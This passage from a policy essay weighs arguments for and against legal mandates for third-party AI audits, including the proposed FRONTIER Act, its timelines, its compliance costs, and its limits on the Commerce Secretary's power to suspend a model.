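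David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase usually means that companies have bent regulation to serve themselves. Anthropic already seems willing to accept embedded evaluators, so that part of the law would burden it less than an unwilling rival. But the waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, because its competitors could use the time to catch up. So Sacks's objection is more convincing as a criticism of who writes the tests than of the whole plan.

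The FRONTIER Act has support from outside the industry. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI audits, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for further changes.

### The case against mandates

AI models change faster than laws. The first Illinois audits will come about 18 months after the governor signed the law. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for writing rules and another year after the first auditor gets its license, so its audits would take at least as long. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. If Congress had written such a test into law that month, it would already have been out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators set lasting goals and let specialists update the methods. The FRONTIER Act would do some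 of this by having auditors propose their own tests and lose their licenses if those tests become obsolete.

A mandate could also require too little. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers deeper access than most legislatures would probably demand. If a law required ten days of black-box access, a developer that had been offering more might cut back to that minimum and tell customers its model had passed. Brundage and colleagues raise a related worry, that companies will aim to score well on an official measure without becoming safer. The history of the New York bill suggests that weak requirements are also easier to enact.

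Large companies can afford rules that would badly hurt a small one. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its recent annualized revenue, while a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4%. High thresholds largely solve this problem, and the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would apply only to a few very large developers. Those developers could still gain an advantage if the official tests suited methods they already used.

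The most serious objection is that officials could misuse the power to block a model. An administration in a dispute with a developer, as Trump's was with Anthropic, might find a safety reason to stop its next release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it includes several limits:

- a first order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding
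- the company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order
- a federal court could review it

Federal officials couldn't cite imminent catastrophic risk to restrict a model under any other power, though they could still cite a different reason, such as export control. These limits make misuse less likely but don't rule it out. Developers already face such pressure without any of these protections, as Anthropic found in June 2026, so a well-written mandate could protect them from arbitrary decisions better than the present voluntary system does.
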